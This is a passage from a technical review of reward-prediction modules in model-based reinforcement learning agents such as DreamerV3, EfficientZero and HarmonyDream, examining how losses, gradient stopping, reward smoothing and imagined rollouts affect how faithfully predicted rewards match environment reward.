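DreamerV3's reward module can easily predict rewards that are far too large when its weights are random. Its possible values run from about −485 million to +485 million, so that one agent can handle rewards of any size. If random weights gave the highest value 0.000001 more probability than the lowest, these two values alone would add about 485 to the predicted reward. In Minecraft, the agent earns only 1 for each milestone on the way to a diamond, so an error of that size would be much larger than any real reward.

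To address this, they set the output weights of both networks to zero at the start. Every value then has the same probability, so the positive and negative values cancel and the predicted reward is 0 for every state. Rounding errors matter at this scale, so they add up the positive and negative values separately, from small to large, before combining them. They report that starting the weights at zero reduced the problem and sped up early learning, but they give no figures.

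Having the reward module predict zero at first only gives it a better starting point than random predictions would. In a task with sparse rewards, zero is already close to right for almost every state, but the module still has to learn which states earn a reward.

### Which losses shape the latent state

The reward module can only use what the latent state contains. To find out which losses determine those contents, Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games with one loss's gradient stopped before it reached the latent state. With the reward gradient stopped, the reward loss still trained the reward module but could no longer change what the latent state contained.

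| Gradient stopped | Median score (human gamer = 1) | Games better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.64 | |
| Reward | 1.68 | 15 / 22 / 18 |
| Image | 0.04 | 3 / 51 / 1 |

The mean score points the other way, falling from 11.33 to 6.18 without the reward gradient. But a few games with weak human reference scores dominate that mean. The 11.33 may also be an error, because the paper's main results give the same mean for a later version of the agent, whose other three averages differ.

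So the images alone usually gave the reward module enough information, but they may not when the reward depends on something tiny. DreamerV2 did unusually badly on Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect this was because the ball occupies a single pixel. The agent's images have 4,096 pixels, so leaving out the ball barely raises the image loss. Without information about the ball, the reward module will make mistakes no matter how well the world model is shielded from the actor and critic.

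For DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues repeated the comparison on 14 varied tasks, but they stopped the reward and value gradients together, so their effects can't be separated. They found that performance depended mostly on image reconstruction. They published learning curves but no table of scores.

The reward gradient seems to matter more without image reconstruction. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) removed DreamerV3's image loss and trained the memory vector to predict an encoding of the next image. Its agent scored 16.2% on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, compared with 14.5% for DreamerV3. Stopping the gradient from the reward module lowered the score to 12.7%. Removing the new prediction loss instead lowered it to 3.2%, so reward prediction helped but could not have trained the latent state by itself.

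All of these ablations measured scores. Testing the separation directly would mean training Dreamer with and without the stop-gradient that protects the world model, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the errors in predicted reward. No published study seems to have done this.

### Agents that let more gradients through

#### TD-MPC2

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, describe an agent for continuous control that plans with a latent model and has no decoder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts it among the strongest model-based agents for such tasks. It trains the encoder, transition function, reward module and critic together on

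L = Σ λᵗ ( ‖z′ₜ − sg(h(s′ₜ))‖² + CE(r̂ₜ, rₜ) + CE(q̂ₜ, qₜ) ).

The first term compares the predicted next latent state z′ with the encoding h of the next observation. The other two are cross-entropy losses on the predicted reward and the predicted action value, and λ gives later steps less weight. The formula's only stop-gradient, sg, applies to the target of the first term. It prevents the encoder from making its encodings easier to predict by changing the target, but it doesn't separate the value loss from the reward loss, so the encoder receives gradients from all three terms.

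The actor's loss, by contrast, updates only the actor. As in MuZero, the value loss doesn't train the reward module's output directly, so any drift has to come through the shared latent state. TD-MPC2 did better than DreamerV3 and other agents across 104 tasks, which shows that an agent can score well when the value loss trains its latent state. The comparison can't show how this affects reward fidelity, because the agents differ in many other ways and the results are returns and success rates.

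#### MuDreamer

*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) combines parts of MuZero and Dreamer. Its agent keeps a decoder for visualisation but stops the decoder's gradient, so image reconstruction no longer shapes the latent state. Instead, the world model is trained to predict the agent's action and the value of each recorded state, in addition to rewards and episode endings. The value prediction uses recorded rewards and a separate network from the critic that learns in imagination. Value and reward prediction have equal weight in the loss.

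On 20 simulated control tasks, MuDreamer averaged 784.7 points and DreamerV3 averaged 739.6. MuDreamer's average fell to 628.8 without the value predictor, and to 505.4 without both the value and action predictors. When Burchi and Timofte replaced the plain backgrounds with videos of driving cars, MuDreamer averaged 517.0 and their own version of DreamerV3 averaged 83.6. In a task where the agent has to catch a ball in a cup, MuDreamer scored 904.5 and DreamerV3 scored 27.9.

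Burchi and Timofte's pictures of the decoded latent states suggest why. In three of the tasks, DreamerV3 reconstructed the background but not the agent's body. A reward module is unlikely to predict the reward from such a latent state. The value loss could make the reward module more faithful here, because it trains the latent state to keep objects that the reward also depends on. They didn't measure reward error, so this is only a likely explanation.

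The result also depends on the task. Hauri and Zenke measured a score of 7.3% for MuDreamer on Crafter, half of DreamerV3's, and attributed the gap to the weak signal that actions provide there.

#### Policy-shaped prediction

*Policy-shaped prediction* (Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, 2024) keeps image reconstruction but weights the image loss by how strongly the actor's output responds to each pixel, averaged over each object found by a pretrained segmentation model. The weights are 90% this measure and 10% uniform, so if the average pixel has a weight of 1, a pixel in an object that the policy ignores has a weight of 0.1. The reward loss keeps its usual weight.

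The actor's loss never updates the world model in this design. The actor still influences it, because the actor's sensitivities determine which reconstruction errors the world model has to correct. Hutson and colleagues also add a network that predicts the agent's previous action from the image encoding. They train the encoder to make this prediction difficult, so that it doesn't use capacity on the visible effects of the agent's own actions.

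The agent was tested on a simulated running cheetah with two backgrounds: the normal one and a complex pattern that depended only on the previous action and the time. A model could learn this pattern perfectly, but learning it would not help with the task.

| Weighting of the image loss | Action-hiding network | Score, normal background | Score, predictable pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DreamerV3) | No | 521.1 | 158.4 |
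| None | Yes | 674.2 | 324.4 |
| By policy and object | No | 653.9 | 231.2 |
| By policy and object | Yes | 712.3 | 383.1 |
| By value, per pixel | No | 381.7 | 445.7 |

Each score averages three runs, and some vary a lot between runs. The action-hiding network alone accounts for a large part of the gain on the patterned background, so the table is weaker evidence for policy weighting than the top and fourth rows suggest.

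The main risk for a reward module is that an object matters to the reward but not yet to the policy. The image loss then gives the object little weight, and only the reward loss can make the latent state keep it. If the reward later changes, as in the cancer simulator described earlier, the model may have dropped information that the new reward depends on. Hutson and colleagues raise this concern, but they also found that their agent adapted quickly to a change of task, which is early evidence against it.

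#### A decoder-free agent from 2026

Morihira and colleagues removed the decoder from DreamerV3 and kept the rest of its training. Their agent, R2-Dreamer, maps the latent state to a list of features and trains each feature to correlate with the matching feature of the encoded image and with none of the others. The reward and value losses train the encoder as they do in DreamerV3. The critic learns from both imagined and recorded states, and the actor learns only from imagined ones. R2-Dreamer trained 1.59 times faster than DreamerV3 with competitive scores on standard tasks. It did much better than DreamerV3 when the researchers shrank task-relevant objects, such as a target reduced to a third of its size.

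Dreamer-CDP and R2-Dreamer both remove the loss that shaped the latent state most in earlier versions of Dreamer. The information available to the reward module then depends more on the remaining losses, which in R2-Dreamer include the value loss.

### What the actor can still exploit

Even with perfect separation, the actor can learn to reach states where the predicted return is high only because the reward module overestimates the reward, since it is trained on the prediction whether or not the state is good. Training the actor doesn't change the module, but it changes which states the actor reaches, and therefore which of the module's errors affect it.

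Suppose an agent can choose between ten actions that all have a true reward of 0, and the reward module's errors are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the actor learns to choose the action with the highest predicted reward, that prediction will be about 1.54 on average, while the actual reward is 0. The module is still unbiased across all ten actions, so testing it on randomly chosen actions would not reveal this overestimate.

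Timor and colleagues showed that random reward errors averaging zero leave the direction of policy training correct on average, but their result concerns noise that changes from rollout to rollout. While the world model is fixed, the same state and action receive the same error every time, so more rollouts would only make the actor more likely to choose the wrong action.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an exact formula for the resulting gap. It concerns agents that must keep a cost below a limit, and their actor learns only from the costs that the world model predicts. Rewritten for rewards, the gap between the imagined and the real return of a policy over a fixed number of steps is the average, over the policy's real trajectories, of

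Σ γᵗ(r̂ₜ − rₜ) + Σ γᵗ⁺¹(V̂ at the model's next state − V̂ at the real next state).

The first sum is the reward module's error. The second is the transition error, which matters only to the extent that it changes V̂, the expected return under the model from that point on. With DreamerV3's 15 imagined steps and discount factor of 0.997, a reward module whose predictions are 0.1 too high at every step would add about 1.47 to the imagined return.

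Both sums use states that the trained policy actually visits, so the gap can be large even when errors on older recordings are small. The errors can also cancel, so a small gap doesn't mean that the reward module is accurate. The theorem can be used to set a safety margin. If bounds on the average errors show that the gap is at most some amount, a policy whose imagined cost is below the cost limit by at least that amount also keeps its real cost within the limit.

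Like MuZero, Dreamer corrects overestimated rewards by acting on them and observing the real reward. This correction can be slow when old recordings outnumber new ones, as happened with DreamerV2 in experiments by Wan and colleagues. It also can't fix overestimates for states that exist only in the model, because the environment never produces them.

Correcting the reward module does not immediately correct the agent either. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, contrasts planning, which uses predictions to choose the next action, with learning in imagination, which carries prediction errors into the policy and the critic. In DreamerV3, if the reward is steady, the 15 predicted rewards make up only about 3% of an imagined return. The rest comes from the critic, which learned from the module's earlier outputs and needs more training to reflect the correction.

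### Measured gaps between predicted and real reward

*Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted with actual returns for an agent that plans in a learned latent model by adjusting its actions to raise the predicted return. This is a demanding case because the search can exploit any error in the model. On Acrobot Swingup, in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, the differences were small across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The researchers suggest that the short planning horizon and replanning at every step helped, and they add that the model generally predicted rewards quite accurately. The comparison covers only returns, on one task and for the trained policy's own behaviour.

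Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Perception into Imagination*, found large errors in reward predictions inside imagined rollouts. Their DreamerV3 agents search mazes for targets and often have to return to one that is out of sight. They measured the reward the module predicted around the moment when the agent would reach a target, minus the reward it predicted when the agent would not reach one. They call this net reward anticipation and note that it is not an accuracy. All agents received the same histories, and every agent's actor and critic could read a memory of where the targets were.

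| Maze and target | Reward module without direct access to the memory | With direct access |
|---|---|---|
| Memory Maze, visible target | 0.482 | 0.679 |
| Memory Maze, remembered target | 0.154 | 0.587 |
| MiniWorld, visible target | 0.582 | 0.860 |
| MiniWorld, remembered target | 0.447 | 0.787 |

In Memory Maze, the reward module without direct access to the memory predicted less than a third as much reward for a remembered target as for a visible one. The encoder also received the memory as part of its observations, but this didn't reliably carry it into the imagined states. Giving the reward module direct access raised the agent's return from 19.69 to 25.20. In MiniWorld, the return rose from 20.83 to 21.83, which is within the uncertainty of the experiment.

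Giving the reward module outdated information was worse than giving it none. In one variant, the memory stored each target's position relative to the agent at the start of the rollout and did not update it as the imagined agent moved. Connecting the reward module to this memory reduced the return from 17.18 to 12.08 in Memory Maze and from 18.52 to 3.37 in MiniWorld. During training on recorded steps, the module had received correctly updated positions, so a test on held-out recordings could have missed the fault.

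Li and colleagues also added a second reward loss. The world model imagines 15 steps using recorded actions, and the loss compares the predicted rewards with the recorded ones. A stop-gradient on the latent states makes this loss train only the reward module. This resembles Talvitie's method of training the module on imagined states.

For agents whose reward module had no direct access to the memory, the extra loss raised the return from 19.12 to 19.69 in the smaller Memory Maze and from 18.09 to 20.83 in MiniWorld, but lowered it from 23.37 to 18.98 in the larger Memory Maze. One possible reason for the drop is that Dreamer samples its imagined states, so a recorded reward may belong to a different outcome from the one the model imagined, as described in the previous section. Li and colleagues always used the extra loss when the reward module had direct access to the memory, so its effect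 in that case is unknown.

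## Weak or altered reward losses: HarmonyDream, DreamSmooth and EfficientZero

How well a reward-prediction loss ties the module to environment reward depends on its weight and target. If the other losses on the shared latent state are much larger, the reward loss has little influence on what the state contains. If the target is something other than the observed reward, the module learns to output that instead.

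### How the image loss can outweigh the reward loss

DreamerV2's image loss sums the errors of all 12,288 numbers in a reconstructed 64 × 64 colour image, while the reward is a single number. In *HarmonyDream*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that the reward loss was about a hundred times smaller than the image loss, although the agent weights both equally. They argue that the latent state then mostly keeps what helps to reconstruct the image, whether or not the reward depends on it.

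In the first section's example, a larger weight on the reward loss moves the reward output closer to its target. One latent number z produced a reward output of 2z, with a target of 2, and a second output of 4z, with a target of 5. Here the second output stands for the image. With a weight of w on the reward loss, the total loss is smallest at z = (w + 5)/(w + 4), so the reward output is 2.4 at w = 1, 2.14 at w = 10 and 2.02 at w = 100.

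Ma and colleagues tried these three weights on simulated robot-arm tasks, and the agents with a larger reward weight learned much faster. They also trained agents on the same 250,000 recorded steps of a task in which the arm has to pull up a lever. In one test recording, the arm failed to lift the lever. Given 15 frames, the model with a weight of 1 predicted that the lever would move with the arm, and it predicted the wrong rewards. The model with a weight of 100 predicted both correctly. This is only one recording, but it shows how a model can generate plausible images and still get the detail that determines the reward wrong.

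The imbalance may also explain the earlier finding that stopping the reward gradient barely changed DreamerV2's median Atari score, since that gradient may have had little effect to begin with. Removing the image loss was not a solution, because agents that learned from rewards alone did worse and their results varied widely.

HarmonyDream sets the weights automatically by training on

L = Σ [ Lᵢ/σᵢ + log(1 + σᵢ) ].

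The sum runs over the image loss, the reward loss and the loss that matches predicted latent states to encoded ones. Each σᵢ is a single trainable number, and 1/σᵢ acts as the weight of that loss. The first term favours a large σᵢ and the second a small one. They balance at

σ = (L + √(L² + 4L))/2,

where L is the average size of the loss. If the image loss averages 1 and the reward loss 0.01, the weights become 0.62 and 9.5, so the weighted reward loss rises from 1% to 15% of the weighted image loss. A simpler version of the rule, with log σ in place of log(1 + σ), would give the reward loss a weight of 100. On one locomotion task, the very large weights that this version produced made the latent-matching loss diverge.

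HarmonyDream's gains were large on tasks where small objects matter. On two hard robot-arm tasks, it succeeded more than 75% of the time on one and more than 90% on the other, while DreamerV2 learned no useful policy. On the Atari 100K benchmark, which allows about two hours of play in each of 26 games, adding its rule to DreamerV3 raised the mean score from 108% to 136.5% of human level and the median from 42% to 67.1%. One game, Gopher, accounts for about half of the rise in the mean. The gain was marginal in Crafter, where the images are clear and the objects are easy to see.

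Unusually, Ma and colleagues also measured reward error, in this case to test whether reconstructing images helps reward prediction. They trained two models on recordings, both with a reward weight of 100, and removed the image loss from one. Given 35 observed steps, each model predicted the rewards of the next 15. The mean squared error was 0.379 with the image loss and 0.416 without it, so reconstructing images helped once the reward loss had enough weight. They published no result for the same test with a reward weight of 1, which would have shown how much the rebalancing itself improves reward prediction.

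Rebalancing leaves the target unchanged. The module still means environment reward, and a reader can use its output without any conversion.

### Why a module can miss rare rewards

A larger weight can't fix every problem, because it multiplies the loss on every reward prediction by the same factor. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, with a reward of 1 at step 50 and 0 everywhere else. A module that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of 0.01, while one that predicts the reward one step late is wrong at two steps and has an error of 0.02. Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) suggest in *DreamSmooth* that this larger error for mistimed predictions is why reward modules fail to predict sparse rewards.

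If the module can tell that the reward will come at one of five steps, each equally likely, it minimizes squared error by predicting 0.2 at all five. The mean error is then 0.008, compared with 0.01 for always predicting 0, so training pushes the module only weakly toward the better prediction. With an absolute error, always predicting 0 is best, because a reward is less likely than not at each of the five steps. Lee and colleagues tried an absolute-error loss on a simulated desk task, and it made the agent significantly worse.

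DreamSmooth plotted DreamerV3's predicted rewards against the real ones in four environments, and the reward module missed many of the sparse rewards in each. In the desk task, the agent earns 300 for each of three jobs done in order, on top of small rewards that typically range from 0 to 10 per step. The module did not reliably detect that the second job was finished, and the agent got stuck after the first. A larger reward module made almost no difference. Drawing half of the training sequences from those with sparse rewards helped, but less than the paper's proposed method.

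That method replaces each recorded reward with a weighted average of the rewards around it:

r̃ₜ = Σ fᵢ rₜ₊ᵢ, with Σ fᵢ = 1.

One of DreamSmooth's filters averages rewards over nine steps, so a reward of 1 at step 50 becomes about 0.11 at each step from 46 to 54. This changes which reward prediction errors produce a large loss.

| Prediction | Mean squared error, original reward | Mean squared error, smoothed reward |
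|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.01 | 0.0011 |
| Correct, but one step late | 0.02 | 0.00025 |

Being one step late used to cost twice as much as ignoring the reward. With smoothing, it costs less than a quarter as much.

With a Gaussian filter, the module predicted most of the smoothed rewards, and returns improved substantially in the desk task, a hand-manipulation task and an earth-moving task. In Crafter, the smoothed module predicted 15 of 19 achievements more reliably than the ordinary one, but the test is easier for the smoothed module. A reward counts as predicted if the output exceeds half the target at that step. The Gaussian filter lowers the peak of a reward of 1 to about 0.13, so an output of 0.07 passes, while the ordinary module has to exceed 0.5. The test also ignores false alarms.

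False alarms seem to matter, because the agent's returns in Crafter were lower with the Gaussian and nine-step filters than without smoothing. To find out why, Lee and colleagues tried two one-sided versions of the averaging filter, one using only current and past rewards and the other only current and future rewards. The version with past rewards worked best, followed by the original centred filter and then the version with future rewards. The centred and future-reward filters also produced more false alarms. A module trained on them has to predict a reward before the event that earns it, and sometimes the event never happens. HarmonyDream's small gain in Crafter suggests that a low weight on the reward loss was not the main problem there either.

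#### What a smoothed reward means

The module now outputs a smoothed reward, and whether a reader can undo the smoothing depends on the filter. One filter uses only past rewards. In the published implementation, with its usual setting, each smoothed reward is 0.7 times the new reward plus 0.3 times the previous smoothed reward, so

rₜ = (r̃ₜ − 0.3 r̃ₜ₋₁)/0.7.

The transform is reversible, but reversing it can amplify prediction errors. Errors of 0.1 in opposite directions at neighbouring steps become an error of 0.19 in the recovered reward. Lee and colleagues prove that smoothing over past rewards also leaves the best policy unchanged if the smoothing corrects for discounting and the state includes the history.

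The Gaussian filter is much harder to reverse. It nearly erases differences in reward between neighbouring steps, so restoring them greatly magnifies small prediction errors. It also uses future rewards, which depend on what the agent does next, so the same state and action can have different correct outputs. The smoothed rewards indicate that a reward is near and roughly how large it is, but not which action earns it.

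DreamSmooth's smoothing is meant to preserve the total reward, but it does not do so near the start and end of an episode, where the published code fills in missing steps by repeating the first or last reward. With the nine-step filter, a reward of 1 on the final step adds up to 1.67 after smoothing, which would exaggerate the value of a task that gives reward only on completion. The agent stores and learns from only the smoothed rewards, so checking fidelity requires logging the original rewards separately.

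### Predicting a running sum of rewards

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, built an agent called EfficientZero on MuZero. Instead of each separate reward, its module predicts the value prefix, a running sum of discounted rewards:

Pₖ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁.

The search uses the rewards only as part of this sum, because it computes Q as Pₖ + γᵏv, where v is the value estimate at the end of the path.

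In Pong, if the player's paddle stays still as the ball approaches, it is easy to predict that the player will soon lose a point, but hard to predict at which step. If the point is equally likely to be lost at the third or fourth of five steps, and there is no discounting, the best predictions of the separate rewards are 0, 0, −0.5, −0.5 and 0. The best predictions of the prefix, the sum of rewards so far, are 0, 0, −0.5, −1 and −1. The separate rewards are therefore uncertain at two steps and the prefix at only one. Ye and colleagues use a recurrent network that reads the imagined latent states in order and outputs a prefix after each, with a training loss at every step.

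The EfficientZero paper tests the agent on Atari 100K with each of its three main changes removed in turn. The consistency loss pulls each predicted latent state towards the encoding of the real next observation. The off-policy correction improves value targets computed from old trajectories.

| Version | Mean (human = 1) | Median (human = 1) | Pong | Qbert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 1.943 | 1.090 | 20.1 | 13,782 |
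| Without value prefix | 1.482 | 0.552 | 16.8 | 6,360 |
| Without consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 | −1.5 | 5,341 |
| Without off-policy correction | 1.475 | 0.836 | 19.5 | 13,638 |

The value prefix clearly helps, but the scores don't fit the explanation very well. Ye and colleagues suggest that it matters more in games with sparse rewards, such as Pong, than in games with frequent ones, such as Qbert. Yet without the prefix, the Qbert score fell by more than half and the Pong score only slightly. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) does not settle the question. It reports a mean of 2.428 and a median of 1.286, and credits much of the improvement to a new kind of value target.

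To compare prediction rather than score, Ye and colleagues recorded 100,000 steps from a half-trained Pong agent, split them into training and validation data, and trained both kinds of module. The module that predicted separate rewards had the lower training loss, but after five imagined steps its validation loss was much higher than the prefix module's. They conclude that it had overfitted the exact timing of the rewards. The two losses may not be directly comparable, since one module predicts a single reward and the other a sum.

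The value prefix is a reversible transform of the rewards. Subtracting one prefix from the next gives

rₖ = (Pₖ₊₁ − Pₖ)/γᵏ,

though this also combines the errors of both prefixes, and the experiments did not test how accurate the recovered rewards are. The reader also has to know that the recurrent network resets after every five steps. With a reward of 1 at each step and no discounting, the outputs are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and then 1 again, and subtracting across the reset gives a reward of −4.

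EfficientZero clips rewards before training, which in Atari agents usually means limiting them to the range from −1 to 1. Rewards of 10 and 100 would then both become 1, and no subtraction could recover the original values.

Editing a reward is also less direct with a value prefix. In a module that predicts separate rewards, someone can remove one by setting its output to 0. With a value prefix, they have to subtract that reward from every later prefix until the reset, or the search will still count it on any path that continues past that step.

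### Predicting rewards by classification

Another change affects how the module represents a number. Cohen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulus*, combine several known improvements in one agent, including classification for rewards and for the critic's values. The target reward is first compressed with

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(1 + |x|).

As in MuZero, the module outputs probabilities for a fixed set of values, here the centres of 128 bins. The agent averages these values, weighted by their probabilities, and undoes the compression. The training target is a narrow bell curve around the compressed reward, which spreads probability over more neighbouring values than MuZero's target does.

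If the reward is predictable, the output equals environment reward up to small rounding errors. If it is uncertain, the output is too low for the same reason as in MuZero, but by more. When rewards of 0 and 100 are equally likely, the output is about 9, compared with about 30 for MuZero and a true mean of 50. Cohen and colleagues define the output as an estimate of the expected reward, but their formula does not estimate it in such cases. Anyone with access to the probabilities could get a much better estimate by undoing the compression before averaging, as DreamerV3 does.

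The imbalance that HarmonyDream corrects should be smaller in Simulus. Simulus represents each observation as a set of tokens (64 for an Atari image) and averages the prediction loss over them instead of summing it, so a larger image does not automatically reduce the relative weight of the reward loss.

### Replaying the examples that the model gets wrong

The same agent also changes which recorded segments the world model trains on. Prioritised sampling picks about 30% of each batch, favouring segments where the world model's loss was high when it last trained on them, and uniform sampling picks the rest. New segments start with a high stored loss of 10, so the model soon trains on them. Missing a reward raises a segment's loss, so prioritised replay could help with rare rewards, although errors in predicting observations also raise the loss.

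Prioritised replay can distort the predicted reward when the outcome is random. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 on 10% of attempts. If the agent samples the successful attempts twice as often as the others, they make up 18% of the training examples, and the module learns to overestimate the reward. The training objective doesn't correct for this. The oversampling that Lee and colleagues tested raises the same concern. The target is still environment reward, but the module learns its average over a distorted sample, and correcting its predictions would require knowing how often the agent sampled each segment.

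Cohen and colleagues switched off classification, prioritised replay and a curiosity bonus one at a time, on eight Atari games and eight continuous-control tasks. Each contributed to the final score, and the curiosity bonus mattered most, especially in continuous control. These ablations measured returns, so they provide little evidence about reward fidelity. The researchers also switched off classification for rewards and values together, so the reward module's contribution can't be separated from the critic's. The eight Atari games were ones where the full agent had improved significantly, so the effects may look larger than they would across all 26.

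The curiosity bonus also limits what we can learn about the agent's goals from the reward module. Four added prediction heads estimate the next observation, and the agent earns extra reward in imagination where they disagree. A stop-gradient keeps these heads from changing the rest of the world model, so the bonus does not alter the reward module directly. But the actor and critic learn from a weighted sum of the predicted reward and the bonus, and in the continuous-control tasks the bonus has ten times the weight of the predicted reward. If the reward module's output were 0 everywhere, the agent would still seek out situations its model can't predict.

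## Reward predictions in imagined states: a lunar-lander study

A reward module can be accurate on held-out recordings, receive no gradients from an actor or critic, and still give the planner wrong reward predictions, because it learns from encoded real observations but the planner applies it to imagined states. Talvitie's video game was an artificial example. A study of a simulated lunar lander found a large error of the same kind in a world model with an ordinary Dreamer-style design.

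### How reward error grows along a rollout

Let z be the correct latent state after some sequence of actions, and ẑ the state that the model imagines for the same actions. The module's error on the imagined state is at most the sum of two parts:

|r̂(ẑ) − r(z)| ≤ |r̂(ẑ) − r̂(z)| + |r̂(z) − r(z)|.

The last term is the module's own error, which remains even when the latent state is right. The term before it is the change in the module's output caused by an error in the latent state. It is at most S × ‖ẑ − z‖, where the sensitivity S is the largest change in output per unit change in the latent state.

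*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* derives how the latent error grows. Each imagined step adds a new transition error of at most ε_T and multiplies the existing error by at most some factor L. If L = 1, the errors simply add up, and the latent state is off by at most kε_T after k steps. Summing over a rollout of H steps without discounting gives

total reward error ≤ S ε_T H(H + 1)/2 + ε_R H,

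where ε_R is the module's largest own error. (The paper counts the reward of the starting state and omits that of the last state, so its formula has H(H − 1)/2. The version here suits modules that read the state an action leads to.)

Suppose the sensitivity is 1, the transition error is 0.01 per step and the module's own error is 0.1 per step. Over 15 steps, the latent errors contribute up to 1.2 and the module's own errors up to 1.5. Over 50 steps, they contribute up to 12.75 and 5. The two contributions are equal at 19 steps. Beyond that, the transition function accounts for more of the bound on reward error, even though its error per step is ten times smaller. A perfect module would lower the 50-step bound only from 17.75 to 12.75.

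The result depends heavily on L:

| Source of reward error | Bound over 15 steps | Bound over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Latent errors, L = 0.9 | 0.79 | 4.1 |
| Latent errors, L = 1 | 1.2 | 12.75 |
| Latent errors, L = 1.1 | 2.0 | 123 |
| Module's own errors | 1.5 | 5 |

A planner can lose up to twice the total, because within the bound it can underestimate the best plan by the full amount and overestimate the plan it picks by the same amount. Over 15 steps with L = 1, it can lose up to 5.4.

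The bound limits the error but doesn't predict it well. The same paper tested models of networks in which each node's state affects its neighbours. In a network where every node connects to every other, the estimated growth factor was about 225 per step, yet the typical error did not grow between 4 and 32 steps. In another type of network, the factor was about 24 and all three training runs diverged. These experiments concern predicted states, not rewards, but the reward bound relies on the same kind of factor. Training also doesn't control ε_R directly, because it reduces the average error on recorded states, while the bound uses the largest error on any state.

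Reward error grows with the horizon in measurements of real agents. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* compares the reward that its robot agent predicts on imagined states with the same module's output on encodings of the frames that actually followed. This comparison excludes the module's own error and isolates the error caused by wrong latent states. On 99 held-out episodes of a block-pushing task, the error rose from 7% of the reward's spread within an episode at one step ahead to 43% at seven steps, the planner's full horizon. This is close to the L = 1 case, where an error of 7% per step would reach 49%. Early in training, repeating the last reward gave better predictions than the agent's beyond one step. Because this agent's reward is inferred, the figures measure how much imagination distorts the module's output but not how well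 that output matches environment reward.

*DWM-RO* (2025), a system for managing networks that combine satellites and ground stations, measured its reward error against observed rewards. The normalised error stayed below 0.15 for up to five imagined steps and then rose steadily, so the system limits rollouts to five steps. A short horizon keeps the reward module on states where it is accurate, but makes planning depend more on the critic.

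### Dividing a data budget between rewards and transitions

An agent that learns by acting gets a reward with every transition. When rewards come from human judgements or expert evaluation, though, labelling them costs extra, and the designer has to split the budget between collecting transitions and labelling rewards. Timor and colleagues use their bound on the error in predicted return to find the best split. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, the bound gave transition error nine times the weight of reward error.

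They assume that each error falls as a power of the number of samples, N^−α for transitions and N^−β for rewards. Minimising the bound for a fixed budget then gives

N_T / N_R = (α/β) × m × (c_R/c_T) × (ε_T/ε_R).

Here N_T and N_R are the numbers of transition and reward samples, c_T and c_R their costs, and m the relative weight of transition error, which is 9 in the example. The errors on the right are those remaining at the best split, so the formula describes that split but doesn't give it directly.

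To estimate the exponents, they built an environment from fixed random neural networks and trained other networks to imitate its transitions and rewards. Transition error fell as 0.34 N^−0.11 and reward error as 90.4 N^−0.96, so ten times as much data cut the reward error by 89% but the transition error by only 22%. They suggest that the reward is easier to learn because it is a single number, while the next state has many components.

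With these curves and m = 9, a budget of 100,000 samples should include about 11,000 reward labels if every sample counts equally toward the budget. With ten million samples, only about 155,000, or 1.6%, should be reward labels, because the reward error is small by then. These numbers are only illustrative, because the curves measure average squared error and the bound uses the largest absolute error.

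Timor and colleagues also tested the formula with sensitivities measured from the value function in place of the worst-case ones in m. The predicted ratio was then typically within 6% of the best one on nonlinear test problems. With the worst-case values, the formula recommended about 2,000 times too many transition samples per reward sample on one benchmark. Measuring the sensitivities requires evaluating the policy in slightly altered models, which they say may be impractical at scale.

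Their result suggests that the reward module is often the easier part to learn, and that later errors in imagined rewards come mostly from the latent states. But their synthetic reward had no sudden jumps, while many tasks give their most important reward in a single step, on an event such as a crash. The module then has to respond strongly to a small difference in the latent state, which makes the sensitivity S in the bound very large.

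### A crash that the model barely imagined

*Predicting Closed-Loop Performance of Latent World Models* (Smolyanskiy, 2026) studies a world model for a standard simulated task in which a spacecraft has to land softly between two flags. The current version, which adds Shock as an author, withdraws several claims made in the first. The agent observes eight numbers, six for the craft's position and motion and two for whether each leg touches the ground. It can fire the main engine, fire the left or right thruster, or do nothing.

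Two people flew 872 episodes, about 181,000 steps, including clean landings, near misses and crashes. The researchers kept 122 of the episodes for validation. The reward module had its own squared-error loss on the observed rewards, and the world model trained on the recorded episodes with no actor or critic. This rules out two of the causes of drift covered so far, a missing reward loss and gradients from the actor and critic.

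A planner then used the model to fly the lander. At every step it sampled 384 sequences of 25 actions, imagined the outcome of each and kept the 48 with the highest predicted reward. It repeated this four times, sampling closer to the best sequences each time, then carried out the first action of the best sequence. There was no critic, so the planner ranked sequences only by the discounted sum of their 25 predicted rewards.

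On ordinary steps, the environment's reward is the change in a score that rises as the craft gets closer to the pad, slower and more upright, minus a small penalty for using fuel. On the last step, the reward is instead −100 if the craft crashes or leaves the screen and +100 if it comes to rest. The simulator uses internal variables that the agent doesn't observe to determine whether the craft has crashed or come to rest.

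At logged crashes, where the true reward was −100, the module predicted about −80 when the encoder received the observation of the crash, but only −7 to −10 when the model imagined the same crash 25 steps ahead. Smolyanskiy and Shock found this in every run they tested. In terms of the bound, the module accounted for about 20 of the error, and imagination added about 70 more. A test on held-out recordings with the encoder switched on would have measured only the module's error of about 20.

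The planner discounts by 0.97 per step, so a crash on the last of the 25 steps should lower a plan's total by about 48. With the imagined reward, the crash lowers the total by 3 to 5, which a slightly smoother descent could outweigh.

Timing errors might explain some of the gap. If the model imagines the crash two steps early, the predicted reward at the step of the logged crash will be wrong even though the total is nearly right. Summing the predicted rewards around each logged crash would distinguish a mistimed crash from a missing one. Smolyanskiy and Shock interpret the gap as a missing event, since imagination "barely" reproduces the rare final events that most of the return depends on.

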